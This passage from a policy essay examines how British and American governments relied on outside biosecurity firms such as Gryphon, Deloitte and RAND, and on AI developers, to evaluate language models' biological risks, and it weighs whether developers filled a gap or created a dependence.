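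The Taskforce complained about a different shortage, of AI researchers. It called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge, and admitted that it could not compete with the companies on pay. These researchers do the elicitation, which biosecurity firms mostly could not provide. The developers did leave fewer of them available to governments, but by hiring them as employees, which they would have done even if they had never contracted any virologists.

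The Taskforce still managed to recruit experienced researchers. Their combined experience grew from three years to 50 in 11 weeks, and to 150 by the end of October 2023. The total is a crude measure, since 30 people with five years each would also reach 150, but the growth was real. Jade Leung left OpenAI to join the team and later became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute. After nearly a year, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

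If Gryphon's contracts had secrecy terms like those OpenAI published in 2025, the firm could take its general knowledge to the British government but perhaps not the test questions it had written. DSIT might then have paid Gryphon to write a second set. This is the most plausible cost that the specialists' contracts imposed on the public, though a separate set is also useful because developers can't train their models on it.

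### Biological testing by 2026

In Britain, outside specialists continued to do for the government much of what Gryphon had done for OpenAI. Under the £950,000 contract of February 2025, Deloitte was to write questions and marking rubrics, recruit experts to set a human baseline, and provide experts to grade answers. The institute would give Deloitte detailed guidance on each piece of work. About 9% of the contract was likely to go to subcontractors for laboratory studies. The institute thus decided what to measure and hired outsiders for their knowledge of biology, much as OpenAI had in 2023.

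The Imperial College trial had a design that none of the developers' published studies used. People with different levels of biological training were to carry out a laboratory task with help from a search engine, a leading language model or a human expert. Including the expert group makes it possible to measure how close the model comes to expert help, which a study with only the first two groups can't do. For example, suppose 10% of participants succeed with a search engine and 20% with a model. If 25% succeed with an expert, the model is nearly as good as the expert, but if 80% do, it is a poor substitute.

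The government also kept using RAND, and not only for biology. From January to July 2026, RAND's European branch had a £348,959 contract to develop ways to spot AI's risks to critical infrastructure, according to DSIT (2026).

The American government had lost much of its expertise in biological threats by then. At the end of the Biden administration, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity, according to three former officials cited anonymously in a Philadelphia Inquirer article. The team shrank quickly after Trump returned to office, and three former officials said that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, two CIA employees with little background in the field, and a part-time worker from RAND.

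The losses went beyond the White House team. The administration closed a health security unit in the National Security Council and emptied the White House pandemic office. It revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. It also broke up parts of the intelligence and homeland security departments that dealt with biological threats. A White House official defended the administration's commitment to biological safety but did not answer questions about staffing.

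These cuts affected people who coordinated agencies and advised leaders, and are not evidence that CAISI lost the staff who test models. But they left the White House with fewer people who could interpret test results and explain to a president whether a higher score on a virology test justified new rules.

Developers have been supplying some of that explanation. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting on biological defence at its headquarters in July 2025. In the summer of 2026, it held a series of briefings with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to a person familiar with them. It also wants to give officials a special model for biological defence. Such contact is useful, but an official with no independent adviser has to rely on the company's view of how dangerous its own product is.

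### A gap filled, or a dependence created

One reading of this history is that the developers filled a gap that governments had left. They started testing in 2022, when nobody required it, and Gryphon learned how to test language models at the developers' expense. Anthropic also seems to have wanted others to run such tests, rather than to keep the experts for itself. In July 2023, it called for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations.

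Anthropic may have had something to gain from its proposal, because a trusted third party could reassure the public without giving the government any power over the company. Anthropic also wanted these third parties to work "between" developers, governments and others, which would still leave a developer with a good deal of influence. The proposal is credible enough as evidence that Anthropic saw a gap, but it doesn't establish who should have filled it.

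On the other reading, the developers' early start made public testing depend on them. They had the models and staff who knew how to draw out a model's abilities, and they had already worked with the specialists whom governments then approached. Paul Christiano, who had advised Anthropic on its rules, also sat on the British Taskforce's advisory board. Governments tested under voluntary agreements, and they tested OpenAI's models against the company's own definition of misuse. Deloitte wrote questions for both Anthropic and the British institute. Its London firm is separate from the American business that bought Gryphon, and the notices don't show whether any former Gryphon staff worked on the British tests. If they did, the same people may have shaped both a developer's test and the government's check on that developer.

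This kind of overlap is not always a problem. The Taskforce's board also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser, so Christiano was only one of several members. A virologist's judgement about where beginners fail will probably be the same whoever pays for it. The wish to keep a client matters more when specialists have to decide whether a result is alarming.

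I think the first reading is right about 2022 and the first half of 2023. Governments were not yet asking for these tests, so the developers could not have taken the specialists away from them. The second is right about much of what came later, but it overstates how much the contracts were to blame. Gryphon kept working for governments, new bidders appeared, and RAND never had to choose between governments and developers. The dependence came mainly from the developers' control of the models, which they would have had even if they had never hired an outside biologist.

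A legal right to test unreleased models would have helped governments much more than a ban on developers hiring biosecurity firms. The ban would have deprived governments of a source of experienced people without giving them any more access to GPT-4. Biden's order gave the government a right only to the companies' test results and left the testing to the developers.
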